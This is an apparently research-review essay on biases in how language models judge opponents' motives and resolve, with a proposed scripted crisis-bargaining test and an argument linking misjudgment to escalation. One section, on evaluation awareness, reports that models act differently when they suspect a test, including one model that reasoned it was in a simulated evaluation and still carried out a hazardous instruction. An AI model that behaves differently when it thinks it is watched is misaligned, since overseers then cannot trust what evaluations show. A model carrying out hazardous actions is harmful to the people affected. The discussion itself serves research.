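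Other biases have no fixed direction, even in judgements of motives. An agent that assumes others are rational will expect the neighbour to do whatever serves its interests, and will be wrong if the leader acts out of pride or fear. An agent that assumes others are like itself will be too trusting or too suspicious, depending on whether it is more or less cooperative than the neighbour. An agent that relies heavily on its instructions may err in opposite directions depending on whether they call the leader reckless or cautious.

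### Less malice and more virtue

The best evidence for a shared direction comes from Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*. They gave models a story from earlier research on people. A physician, Dr Bauer, learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services the colleague never provided. Dr Bauer either keeps quiet or reports the fraud to the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a newspaper. Raters then score, from 1 to 6, statements about four possible motives: duty, concern for others, self-interest and intent to harm.

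When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, Gemma 4 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, rated his concern for others 0.87 to 1.16 points higher than people did, and his self-interest 0.87 to 1.24 points lower. It rated his intent to harm 0.47 to 0.97 points lower than people did, whatever he chose to do. It rated his duty about the same as people did when he reported inside the clinic, but 1.36 points higher when he reported to a newspaper.

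Nine other models differed from people in the same direction on three of the motives. Four were recent Claude models and five were older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All ten models judged a whistleblower to have more concern for others, less self-interest and less intent to harm than people did.

Gemma's ratings weren't always more favorable than people's, though. When Dr Bauer kept quiet, it rated him lower than people did on all four motives, including duty and concern for others. It seems to rate someone more favorably than people do only when that person has done something admirable.

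Gemma also rarely suggested malice when it could answer freely. In a similar story, an insurance employee learns that colleagues have given customers misleading advice. 201 people explained in their own words why he acted as he did. Depending on what he did, 8.5% to 16.3% of their answers mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues, compared with 0% to 1% of Gemma's.

When the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge against his colleagues, the figure rose to between 55% and 93%. Adding a sentence about him moving an armchair left it at 0% to 7%, so the grudge caused the rise, not just the extra text. Gemma can therefore infer malice when the story gives a reason for it. But the human participants never saw the grudge sentence, so we don't know whether 55% to 93% is too much suspicion or too little.

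### Was the malice missing or hidden?

Gemma might barely represent malice in these stories, or it might represent malice but leave it out of its answers, perhaps because its training discouraged such accusations. To find out which, Wu and Shi used linear probes, which are formulas like those Sobotka and colleagues fitted to a model's hidden state.

They fitted one probe per motive, using short texts about 70 everyday events. Each event appeared in several versions that differed only in the stated motive. The researchers then read the hidden state just before Gemma rated Dr Bauer, and put the probe's output and the rating on a common scale:

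index = (score − opposite) / (stated − opposite).

Here "stated" is the average score for texts that state the motive outright, and "opposite" is the average for texts that state its opposite. Duty is paired with intent to harm, and concern for others with self-interest. Suppose Gemma rates duty at 5 on average for texts that state it and 2 for texts that state an intent to harm. If it rates Dr Bauer's duty at 5.5, the index is 1.17, compared with an average of 1 for texts that state duty outright.

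The table shows the results when Dr Bauer reported the fraud to the authorities.

| Motive | Internal reading | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Intent to harm | 0.16 | 0.01 |

The internal readings for self-interest and intent to harm were not clearly higher than Gemma's ratings, as they would be if Gemma were hiding suspicion, so Wu and Shi conclude that Gemma represented the malice only weakly. For duty and concern for others, the ratings were much higher than the internal readings, so they conclude that Gemma reported more virtue than it represented.

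To check that the probes could detect malice, the researchers added a sentence saying that Dr Bauer wanted to harm his colleague, and the internal reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. Giving Dr Bauer a grudge raised the internal reading by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20.

Adding a sentence that made the two doctors rivals for a job raised Gemma's rating of self-interest by 0.50, but raised the internal reading by only 0.03. The probe for self-interest apparently missed most of what changed the rating. If probes detect stated motives better than implied ones, that could also explain some of the apparent inflation of virtue, since the original story only implies that Dr Bauer cares about others. The evidence against hidden malice is also limited. The gap for intent to harm was not distinguishable from zero, but the estimates were too uncertain to rule out modest suppression.

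Wu and Shi also shifted Gemma's hidden state toward the texts about intent to harm. With a large enough shift, its average rating of that motive matched people's, and its rating of self-interest came close. But its rating of concern for others went from 0.53 to 0.78 points too high. The malice the probes measure therefore seems to influence the ratings, but one adjustment couldn't make all four match people's.

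The story's main limit as evidence about negotiation is that Dr Bauer isn't the model's opponent and gains nothing by misleading it. The conflict of interest in a negotiation might remove the model's charitable reading of motives, as the grudge did. Dr Bauer is also fictional and has no true motive, so the comparison with people doesn't establish whose judgment is right, and people may see too much malice.

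### Reading hostility into ambiguous behaviour

In psychology, hostile attribution bias is the tendency to see other people's behaviour as intentionally hostile. *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (Lyu, Combs and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver who takes being cut off as deliberate aggression and responds by tailgating. The questionnaire describes 15 unpleasant incidents, five deliberate, five accidental and five ambiguous, and asks why the other person acted that way. It could be a useful test for language models, especially the accidental incidents, where a hostile explanation is wrong, but Lyu and colleagues used models only to score people's answers.

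*What Did They Mean?* (2026) asked GPT, Claude and Gemini models directly about ambiguous behaviour in dating, teaching, work and friendship. Across 72 responses, the models rarely left the question open, and different models could give confident but conflicting explanations of the same situation. That looks more like overconfidence than a shared tendency toward charity or suspicion.

To test whether a model leans towards one reading of someone's intentions, researchers need incidents that don't favour either reading. *Reading Too Much Into It?* (2026) uses accounts in which someone's behaviour doesn't quite match another cue, so their attitude stays unclear. These accounts can show which way a model leans, but not whether it is wrong, because they have no correct answer.

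### Expecting people to be rational

Most people would take a certain $40 over a 50% chance of $100, even though the gamble is worth $50 on average. An observer who expects people to maximise their average winnings will predict the wrong choice. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five models from 2024 to predict people's choices in thousands of such problems, and found that the models made this error.

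When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices correlated at 0.94 with the option that pays more on average, compared with only 0.48 for people's actual choices. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were closer to what people had chosen.

People also assume that others are more rational than they really are. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and people to infer someone's preferences from their choices, the model's answers had a correlation of 0.97 with people's answers. A study that used human judges as the standard would have found almost no error, because the judges and the model make a similar mistake.

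In a dispute, assuming that the other side is rational can cause errors in either direction. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and both get nothing if the other refuses. A purely self-interested player should accept any positive offer, but Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, notes that people often reject offers below about 30% of the sum. An agent that offers $10 out of $100 because it expects a rational reply will underestimate how willing the other player is to refuse.

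In the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a purely self-interested player should always defect, because nobody can retaliate. Yet *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) cites human cooperation rates of 10% to 20% in final rounds. An agent that expects everyone to defect will therefore be slightly too suspicious.

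Newer models attribute more rationality to other AI models than to people. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, tested 28 models on a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone reasons perfectly and knows that the others do too, everyone picks 0. Twenty-one of the models guessed differently depending on the kind of opponent, with a median guess of 20 against people and 0 against other AI models.

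A guess of 20 makes sense if the model expects the others to average 30. Kim reports that people most often guess between 22 and 33, so that expectation is reasonable. Affonso cites a typical first guess of about 37, which would mean the models slightly overestimated how far people reason. Either way, the 21 models did not simply assume that people would play as AI models do.

The models could have produced these results without the self-awareness Kim infers from them, by learning from their training text that computers play more logically than people. Telling the models that their opponents were AI models "like you" left the median guess at 0.

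### How instruction tuning changes predictions

Companies first train a base language model, which only learns to continue text. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of. If people prefer fair and cooperative answers, this training might also make the model expect others to be fair and cooperative.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of open-weight models, each pair consisting of a base model and its tuned version. The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in repeated games, such as whether to accept an offer. Predicting when someone will refuse an offer is close to judging resolve.

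The base model did better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. But tuned models did better in the first round of bargaining, by 61 to 32, before base models did better from the second round onward, by 82 to 4. Tuned models also did better on one-shot games, where their predictions were closer to textbook solutions. Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning shifts predictions toward how people should behave, which helps until past retaliation and favours start to matter.

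The study doesn't show whether the tuned models were too trusting, because it scored them by correlation. If a model overestimated every chance of acceptance by 20 percentage points, its correlation would be unchanged, but a signed error would show the bias.

Wu and Shi also tried to compare tuned and base versions of Gemma, but the base version used such a narrow range of ratings that the main comparison was uninformative. The probes detected no more intent to harm in the base version than in the tuned one, so there is no sign that tuning made the model less suspicious.

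### Calling the opponent competitive

A description of the opponent can change a model's expectations even when it has no bearing on what the opponent will do. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), models played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted counterparts. The researchers called each counterpart cooperative or competitive, or said nothing was known about it, but the label had no effect on the script. One version of the counterpart was generous, always rewarding cooperation and often forgiving defection.

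Before each round, the player estimated how likely the counterpart was to cooperate. The table shows the average estimates before the last round against generous counterparts, on a scale from 0 (will defect) to 1 (will cooperate). Each figure averages the results for three patterns of facial expression that the counterparts showed.

| Player | Counterpart called cooperative | Counterpart called competitive |
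|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

After 19 rounds, the label made almost no difference to people, but it still made a large difference to Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. Some of the models' reliance on it may be reasonable, because the label matters more in the last round, when a selfish player has good reason to defect. GPT-5.2 was also slower to cooperate with counterparts called competitive, and its own defections may have provoked some in return. Still, 0.25 seems to reflect far too much suspicion of a counterpart that always rewarded cooperation.

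GPT-5.2 defected in the last round against every generous counterpart, including those it predicted would cooperate. Defecting earned more points whatever the counterpart did, so these defections don't show that GPT-5.2 was suspicious. Its predictions of cooperation suggest that it didn't assume the counterpart would reason as it did. If it had, it would have predicted defection every time.

### Comparing the directions

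The table brings these results together with those from earlier experiments.

| Setting | Compared with | Direction of error | Agreement between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower's motives (Wu and Shi) | People's ratings | Too charitable | All ten models |
| Choices between gambles (Liu and colleagues) | People's choices | Too rational | All five models when reasoning step by step |
| Grocery haggling | Model judges' credulity scale | Neutral to slightly credulous | Depends on the judge |
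| Diplomacy messages | Senders' own labels | Too suspicious, the reverse of people's truth bias | One small model tested |
| Last round with a generous counterpart (de Melo and colleagues) | The script | Too suspicious after a hostile label | Large for GPT-5.2, small for Claude |
| Nuclear crises (Payne) | Opponent's next move | Too low for GPT-5.2, too high for Gemini, near zero for Claude | None |

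The models agree most in the first two rows, where there is no opponent. When someone could gain by misleading or outplaying the agent, the direction of the errors varies or the evidence for it is weak. Only the crisis games come close to measuring resolve, and they do so indirectly.

### Opposite biases cancel out

Teo lists 15 studies and concludes that models are consistently fairer, more cooperative or closer to textbook play than people. But many of those studies tested only a few early models, and Teo took most of the results from abstracts. Affonso tested 25 models on 38 games and found that cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Those two rates average 36.5%, almost exactly the 37% that Affonso cites for people in one-shot games. Pooling the two models would therefore suggest that they cooperate about as often as people,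 when one cooperates far less and the other far more.

The same can happen with errors of judgment. If wᵢ is model i's share of the cases and bᵢ is its signed error, then

pooled signed error = Σ wᵢ × bᵢ.

If one model overestimates resolve by 50 points, another underestimates it by 50, and each supplies half the cases, the pooled error is zero even though both models are biased. The pooled error also depends on how often each model was tested. If three-quarters of the cases came from the model that overestimates, the pooled error would be +25, and a reader might conclude that models in general overestimate resolve.

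Pooling results can also hide a bias within one model. An agent that trusts anyone labeled cooperative and distrusts anyone labeled competitive may have an average error of zero if half of its counterparts have each label. Researchers need to report errors separately for each model and each label.

### Three meanings of "systematic"

Researchers might call an error systematic if all models share it. The models' charitable ratings of whistleblowers fit that definition, at least compared with people's ratings, but their errors in judging resolve don't, since even the three models in Payne's crises erred in different directions.

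They might instead mean that a particular model keeps making the same error. The evidence for this is weak. GPT-5.2 expected too little aggression in Payne's crises but too little cooperation from generous counterparts that were labeled competitive. Because the tasks differ, this doesn't prove that its bias is unstable, but it gives no reason to assume that a bias measured in one setting will appear in another. Affonso found something similar in models' own play, where those that cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma didn't demand less when bargaining.

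A bias may also disappear when a company releases a new version. In Affonso's tests, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. These figures measure actions. Beliefs about opponents may be more stable, but researchers would need to test each new version to find out.

A third meaning is that the description of the situation predicts the error. This has better support, because a grudge or a hostile label changed models' judgments in the expected direction. The country named can also matter. When Jensen and colleagues asked models to advise North Korea in a nuclear crisis, the models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use 31.1% of the time on average, compared with 19.9% for Pakistan, the next highest. But Claude chose these options more often for France and Pakistan than for North Korea.

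That experiment measured what models did when advising a country, so it doesn't show how they would expect that country to act as an opponent. Researchers could test this by swapping the countries' names in an otherwise identical dispute, as *Poli-Bias* (2026) does to look for bias in models' legal judgments of conflicts.

A description can reliably change an agent's estimate without making it wrong. An agent should expect more risk from a leader who is accurately described as reckless. If the description is wrong, or the agent gives it too much weight, the same change makes the agent too suspicious. To determine the direction of the error, an experimenter has to know how much the description reveals about the counterpart's behaviour.

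## How to test judgments of resolve

An experimenter who writes the counterpart's rules can decide exactly how much a description, a threat or an old bluff reveals about its resolve. The test below uses such a counterpart to isolate errors in judging it. The full test is only a proposal, but researchers have tried most of its parts separately, in price bargaining, Werewolf and medical diagnosis.

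### A counterpart with a hidden cost of conflict

An agent and a scripted counterpart both claim a province, which is worth 100 points to the counterpart. Each dispute has four steps.

1. A program draws the counterpart's cost of fighting, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 250 points. The agent never sees it.
2. The counterpart may send a signal. In some disputes it can threaten for free, and in others it can pay 30 points to mobilise.
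3. The agent states the probability that the counterpart will fight if pressed.
4. The agent concedes or presses on. If it presses on, the counterpart fights if its cost is below 100 and otherwise gives way.

The counterpart would therefore fight in 40 disputes out of 100, as in the earlier example. If counterparts that would fight always threaten, and half of the others do too, the correct probability that a counterpart would fight after making a threat is again 57.1%. The nearest existing test is TERMS-Bench, by Zhang and colleagues, but its scripted buyers and sellers never had to decide whether to fight.

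The agent needs enough information to reach the correct answer. In an easy version, the instructions state the 40% and the 50%, so an agent could pass by applying Bayes' rule without understanding threats. In a harder version, the agent sees how 50 earlier disputes ended and has to estimate both rates. The experimenter then calculates the posterior from the same disputes and the range of rates that the instructions allow. An agent that passes the easy version and fails the harder one can do the arithmetic but hasn't learned how often this kind of counterpart bluffs.

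The experimenter should calculate the posterior from the software that runs the game, since a written description can differ from it. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects such a mistake in its first version, which took its target rate of 0.340 from payoffs that did not match the software. In the paper's bluffing game, each player receives a private number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one, and the opponent may challenge the claim. In the game the models played, a third of the claims worth challenging are bluffs in equilibrium.

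### Changing one thing at a time

The table shows how the correct answer changes between versions of the dispute. The figures are illustrative.

| What the agent sees | Chance that the counterpart will fight |
|---|---|
| A free threat | 57% |
| Mobilisation, which 10% of weak counterparts would pay for | 87% |
| Mobilisation under a reversed rule | 12% |
| A free threat from a counterpart that bluffed in all three earlier chances | 46% |
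| A free threat from one that bluffed in none of them | 76% |
| A free threat from a leader accurately described as reckless | 75% |
| A free threat from a leader accurately described as cautious | 33% |
| Restraint on an earlier turn, then a final turn | 25% |
| The free threat, retold as a patent dispute | 57% |

Mobilisation is better evidence than a free threat here only because fewer weak counterparts use it. In a control version, half of them would mobilise, so the correct answer would fall back to 57%. An agent that still gave a higher figure would be responding to the expense of mobilising itself. Under the reversed rule, borrowed from the model by Sawada and colleagues, half of the weak counterparts mobilise and only 10% of the firm ones do. These rates are in the instructions, so an agent that still treats mobilisation as a sign of firmness is ignoring the instructions. Experimenters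 could also add other signals, such as the instalment costs modelled by Patell and Guest, which a sender commits to incur over time.

To generate the record of bluffing, the program first chooses, with equal probability, whether weak counterparts of this kind threaten 20% or 80% of the time. Three earlier disputes in which the counterpart gave way then provide evidence of which rate is more likely. With a longer record, the experimenter can also vary where the bluffs appear. Their order doesn't change the posterior, but it may affect the agent's judgment. When Sobotka and colleagues examined Llama's hidden states in the fifteenth round of a game, they could recover the opponent's first and latest moves most easily and those in the middle least easily. An agent with that weakness might overlook bluffs in the middle of the record.

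The deadline version needs a rule for when the counterpart waits. While turns remain, the counterpart fights only if its cost is below 50. On the final turn, it fights if its cost is below 100. If the agent pressed earlier and the counterpart didn't fight, the counterpart's cost must be at least 50, so there is a 25% chance that it will fight on the final turn. An agent that mistakes the earlier restraint for weakness will estimate a chance close to zero, much as Claude misread GPT-5.2 in Payne's crises.

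Deadlines may also change the agent's own choices. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), model agents played a repeated game in which each side chose whether to attack, and war was more likely when the agents knew when the game would end. This is one reason to record the stated probability as well as the choice.

One version of the test describes each leader as reckless or cautious, and 60% of the reckless leaders would fight, compared with 20% of the cautious ones. In a second version, the labels are random and the agent is told this, so it should estimate a 57% chance of fighting for both groups. Comparing the agent's estimates in the two versions shows whether it gives the descriptions the right weight.

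Finally, the patent dispute replaces the province with an invention and the cost of war with legal fees, but keeps every number the same. Payne's models had clearly absorbed the literature on crises. Claude reasoned explicitly about commitment in 85% of its games, Gemini in 71% and GPT-5.2 in 62%. Models this familiar with crises might recall how such stories usually end and neglect the evidence about the counterpart they face. Sobotka and colleagues similarly recast their matrix games as financial decisions and The Chameleon as a hunt for a corporate spy. Their main results held, though none of these games involved threats of force.

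### The stake at which the agent switches

Suppose the agent gains G points if it presses on and the counterpart gives way, loses L if the counterpart fights, and gets nothing if it concedes. If q is the chance of a fight, pressing on is better when

(1 − q) × G > q × L.

The experimenter fixes L at 100, repeats the dispute with different values of G, and finds the value G* at which the agent switches from conceding to pressing on. For an agent that only cares about points, the belief behind its choices is

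q = G* / (G* + L).

An agent that correctly puts the chance of resolve at 57.1% switches when the gain reaches 133 points. An agent that switches at 83 points is acting as if the chance were 45%, so it underestimates resolve by about 12 percentage points.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) have already inferred beliefs from choices in this way. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three subjects, including Werewolf. Some questions asked for a probability and the rest for a decision. They framed the same decision as a rule (vote against the player if the chance that they are the werewolf is above one third), a comparison of errors (missing the werewolf is twice as bad as expelling a villager) or a bet at 2:1 odds. The strongest models acted almost as if they based all their answers on one estimate. For the best of them, a single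 stated probability predicted the other answers over 90% as well as all the remaining answers combined. This suggests that asking a strong model for a probability is often good enough, at least for one-off decisions like these.

Weaker models often required a higher probability before acting when the question was framed as a bet. Smolin and Wilder point out that this could be risk aversion, which is a serious problem for inferring beliefs from choices about war. An agent that is averse to fighting itself will concede more often than its estimate implies, so it will seem to overestimate the counterpart's resolve. As a control, the experimenter can tell the agent that the chance of a fight is 57.1%, with no threat to interpret, and find its switching point. If the agent switches at 200 points both in this control and after a real threat, it has judged the threat correctly and is simply cautious.

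People's choices can also differ from their stated beliefs. Bradley (2024), in *Real-effort and Communication*, found that people trusted a promise more often if it had taken the sender more effort, but didn't rate such promises as more trustworthy.

Letting the agent choose how much to bet on whether the counterpart will fight is quicker than trying many values of G. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), a pilot with fictional money, bets of 40,000 coins or more were right about 99% of the time, and tiny bets were much less reliable. The size of a bet shows how confident the agent is, but it doesn't convert directly into a probability.

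### Asking without disturbing the choice

Asking for a probability can change the move that follows, so it is safer to ask in a separate copy of the conversation. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this with medical diagnoses in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They then tested whether the stated probabilities contained all the information the models had, without assuming anything about the models' preferences.

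Suppose an agent gives a 60% chance that a counterpart will fight, whether or not the counterpart has a history of bluffing, but presses on only against habitual bluffers. Its actions then help predict who will fight even after accounting for its stated probability, so the agent has used information that it left out of its answer. Yamin and colleagues found some sign of this in all 16 of their combinations of model and medical task. The effect was small for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, where knowing the action reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by 5% to 6% on average. For Llama 4 Scout, the reduction was 15%.

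When a model reasons before it answers, a separate copy might arrive at a different estimate from the one behind the original agent's move. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and about half of the variation in the models' probabilities depended on which line of reasoning they happened to follow. It would be better to let the agent reason first, then copy the conversation with that reasoning included and ask one copy for a probability and the other for a move.

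### Giving the agent the right number

Even if an agent's estimate and its choice match, the estimate may not have caused the choice. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a model's conclusions about a scripted opponent correlated with its next action, but the opponent's earlier moves could have produced both.

The experimenter changes only the agent's estimate of the chance of a fight. Suppose G and L are both 100, so the agent should concede whenever that chance is above 50%. After hearing a free threat, the agent estimates the chance at 45% and doesn't concede, which loses 14 points on average. The experimenter then replays the dispute with a probability written into the agent's instructions.

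| Probability supplied | Choice if the estimate drives the action | Choice if the agent ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| 45%, its own answer | Presses on | Presses on |
| 57%, the exact posterior | Concedes | Presses on |
| 30%, deliberately wrong | Presses on | Presses on |

If the agent concedes when given the exact posterior, its original mistake was probably one of judgment. If it still presses on, a better estimate wouldn't have helped. The row that gives the agent its own answer is a control, because an agent may follow a number in its instructions that it would have disregarded in its own reasoning. If repeating the answer changes the agent's choice, the agent probably wasn't using that answer before. A matching trial, in which the agent would otherwise concede, is needed to test whether the wrong number can also make it press on.

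Giving Zhang and colleagues' bargaining agents exact posteriors helped surprisingly little, but some of those agents may have accepted the posteriors and been unable to plan their offers around them. In this test the agent only has to compare one probability with one threshold, so poor planning is a much less plausible explanation if it still fails.

### 385 outcomes or 16 answers

Without a known posterior, an experimenter has to learn how often counterparts fight by watching them. To estimate a frequency p to within d, with 95% confidence, takes about

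n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

independent outcomes. For a frequency near 50% and a margin of 5 percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or 385.

A known posterior removes this noise because the experimenter compares the agent's answer with 57.1%, not with what one counterpart happened to do. The only noise left is the variation in the agent's answers from run to run. If those answers have a standard deviation of 10 points, 16 of them are enough to measure the average error to within 5 points.

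The saving matters most when there are many versions to compare. Two signals, three records, two deadlines, three descriptions and two wordings make 72 combinations. The test would need 27,720 disputes at 385 per combination, compared with 1,152 at 16 per combination.

Measuring how often an agent presses on at a given stake can still take up to 385 runs, even if the experimenter knows the posterior exactly, because each choice is only a yes or a no. Sixteen answers to one wording give a precise estimate only for that wording. To generalize about crises, the experimenter has to write many different scenarios.

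### How people judge resolve

In *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, the political scientists Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2019) studied which cues people use to judge a country's resolve. They ran a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a description and estimates how much each one affects people's judgments. Members of the American public relied heavily on a country's capabilities, its stakes in the dispute, its signals and its past actions. They also saw democracies as less resolved than autocracies, although a well-known theory holds that audience costs make democracies' threats more credible. A group of elite decision makers agreed with the public about democracies and interpreted costly signals similarly.

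A model could answer the same questions, and comparing its answers with people's would show whether it uses the same cues. The size of each effect matters as well as its direction. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) analysed people's and models' credibility ratings of political headlines in the same way. People rated headlines from their own side as more credible than those from the other side. GPT-5.2 reproduced 86% of that gap, while another model reproduced 36%.

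But the conjoint experiment can't show whether people or models judge resolve accurately, because an imaginary country has no true resolve. Testing accuracy would require people as well as models to face the scripted counterpart. The data that Shapira and colleagues used include a precedent, two games in which 195 people played ten rounds against strategies fixed in advance. Regime type would make a good first comparison. The experimenter could call half the counterparts democracies, tell everyone that the label is random, and see whether people or models are better at ignoring it.

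### Will the agent recognise the test?

Some tests tell models that they are being tested. *Crisis-Bench* (2026), which puts models in charge of a company's public relations, tells them that they are in a "controlled academic experiment" and that refusing to answer would ruin it. A test of resolve would be hard to hide anyway. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform, so being given such a task is good evidence of a test.

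It's unclear how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which doing so had little or no effect on open-weight models' answers. In the robot-control tests of *SayDo* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it seemed to suspect a test and 39% of the other hazardous episodes. But in one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated evaluation and still carried out the hazardous instruction.

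The direction of the distortion depends on what the agent suspects. According to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a model may behave worse than it would in reality if it thinks its surroundings are simulated, and better if it thinks someone is checking its conduct. In a dispute over a province, an agent that suspects a simulation might press on because nobody can get hurt, while one that suspects it is being checked might concede to look peaceful.

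An agent that suspects a test has no obvious reason to misstate the chance that its counterpart will fight, so suspicion should distort stated probabilities less than choices, unless the agent expects a trick. The experimenter can check this by running the same dispute as an open game for points and as a realistic crisis. The correct posterior is the same in both. If only the agent's choices differ, suspicion has probably changed its goals rather than its beliefs. In the terms of *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), however, an open game may measure the intended ability well in a setting that doesn't resemble real use.

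### Scripts, people and other models

A script is also simpler than a real opponent. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) tested a simulated witness for training lawyers. The witness's individual answers were plausible, but over longer exchanges its testimony was smoother and more compressed than that of real witnesses. Such differences are less likely to appear in disputes with few messages, but an agent that does well in those disputes might still fail in a long negotiation.

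A more specific objection is that real resolve isn't fixed in advance. *Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining* argues that when one side comes to see the other as firmer, its own resolve may weaken, which may make the other side firmer still. A survey experiment on people close to the policy elite found evidence of this reasoning. The script can include a simple version of this feedback. If each concession by the agent lowers the counterpart's cost of fighting by 25 points, one concession raises the share of counterparts that would fight from 40% to 50%. The experimenter can still calculate the posterior, but the agent now has to notice that its own concessions have made the counterpart more likely to fight.

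Unlike the script, which has a built-in level of resolve, a language model opponent may not have one at all. Its willingness to fight can depend on details that shouldn't matter, such as the language of the instructions in Touchent's game. To check, researchers could adapt the method of Smolin and Wilder, who tested whether one hidden number, the belief, could predict a model's answers to many different questions. The equivalent test here is whether one hidden cost of conflict predicts when a model will fight across different prizes, languages and wordings.

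If it does, "resolve" usefully describes that model, and an observer can try to estimate it. If it doesn't, the observer can only estimate how often the model would fight in this exact situation. The experimenter would have to replay the same moment with the opponent up to 385 times to establish the true answer.

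## From misjudged resolve to escalation

An agent that did badly on such a test would not necessarily start more fights. To conclude that it would, we need four premises:

1. Agents estimate how firm the other side is.
2. Their estimates err in a direction that matters.
3. They act on those estimates.
4. Nothing corrects the error in time.

If all four hold, some disputes will escalate, meaning they become more damaging or more hostile, when better judgment would have prevented it.

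### When a 12-point error starts a fight

In the 100 hypothetical disputes, 40 of the 70 threats are real, a probability of 0.571, but an observer who overestimates how often weak opponents bluff puts it at 0.455. Suppose that pressing on wins 1 point if the opponent yields and loses 1 if it fights, while conceding scores nothing. If q is the probability that the threat is real, pressing on scores on average

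(1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q,

which is positive only when q is below 0.5.

An observer with the correct estimate should concede, because pressing on would lose an average of 0.143 points per threat. The mistaken observer presses on because doing so seems to gain 0.091 points per threat. Over the 70 threats, this observer wins 30 points, loses 40 and gets into 40 fights that an accurate observer would have avoided.

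As before, whether the error matters depends on the stakes. Let G be the gain if the opponent yields, L the loss if it fights, and C the cost of conceding. Pressing on is then better when

q < (G + C) / (G + L).

| Gain if the opponent yields | Cost of conceding | Loss if it fights | Press on when q is below | Choice at the correct 57.1% | Choice at the mistaken 45.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% | Concede | Press on |
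| 1 | 0 | 10 | 9% | Concede | Concede |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 55% | Concede | Press on |
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 82% | Press on | Press on |

In the second row, a fight is ten times as bad as victory is good, so both observers concede. An observer with those stakes would have to underestimate resolve by about 48 percentage points, not 12, before the error changed its choice. In the last row, conceding is nearly as bad as fighting, so both observers press on. They get into 40 fights, none of which comes from misjudging the opponent. Instructions that describe defeat as a catastrophe can therefore make an agent escalate even if its estimates are perfect.

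### How well the premises hold

Agents can form estimates of the other side when asked. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), agents named their negotiating partner's top priority correctly 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. It is less clear that they do so unprompted. An agent can also act only on its own payoffs and instructions, and some of the war games below gave it little other information.

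The same agents misjudged their partner's reservation price by 22.9 points on a 100-point scale. If the true limits were spread evenly over that scale, an agent that always answered 50 would miss by 25 on average, so these estimates may have been little better than a guess. The figure doesn't show whether the agents guessed too high or too low, and different models don't seem to err in the same direction when they judge resolve.

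Errors in judging resolve can cause extra fights even when they don't all lean the same way. Suppose an observer is right on average about the 70 threats, but answers 0.471 half the time and 0.671 the other half, regardless of which threats are real. It will press on against the 35 threats where it answers 0.471 and get into 20 fights. Random errors can only add fights here because the right choice is to concede, but they would have the opposite effect if the right choice were to press on.

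Support for the third premise comes mainly from one-off decisions, where Smolin and Wilder found that strong models acted almost as if they had a single estimate in mind. The belief-action gap is a serious objection in longer negotiations. In the car sales that Cosentino and colleagues studied, agents often knew what the other side wanted and still bargained poorly. But the gap doesn't make agents safe, because an agent may judge a threat correctly, ignore its own estimate and press on.

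On the fourth premise, experience corrects a 12-point error slowly. The mistaken observer expects 45.5% of threats to be real and finds that 57.1% are. It would have to press on against about 72 threats, about 41 of which would lead to fights, before that gap reached twice its standard error.

The operator couldn't rely on the agent's stated confidence to spot a misjudgment either. In *Mind or Message?*, stated confidence averaged 0.537 when agents had named the top priority correctly and 0.520 when they hadn't. A rule that sent low-confidence cases to a person would flag wrong answers only slightly more often than right ones. That person may also be too slow to help. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) notes that today's institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough, and predicts that some of them will become agent-only.

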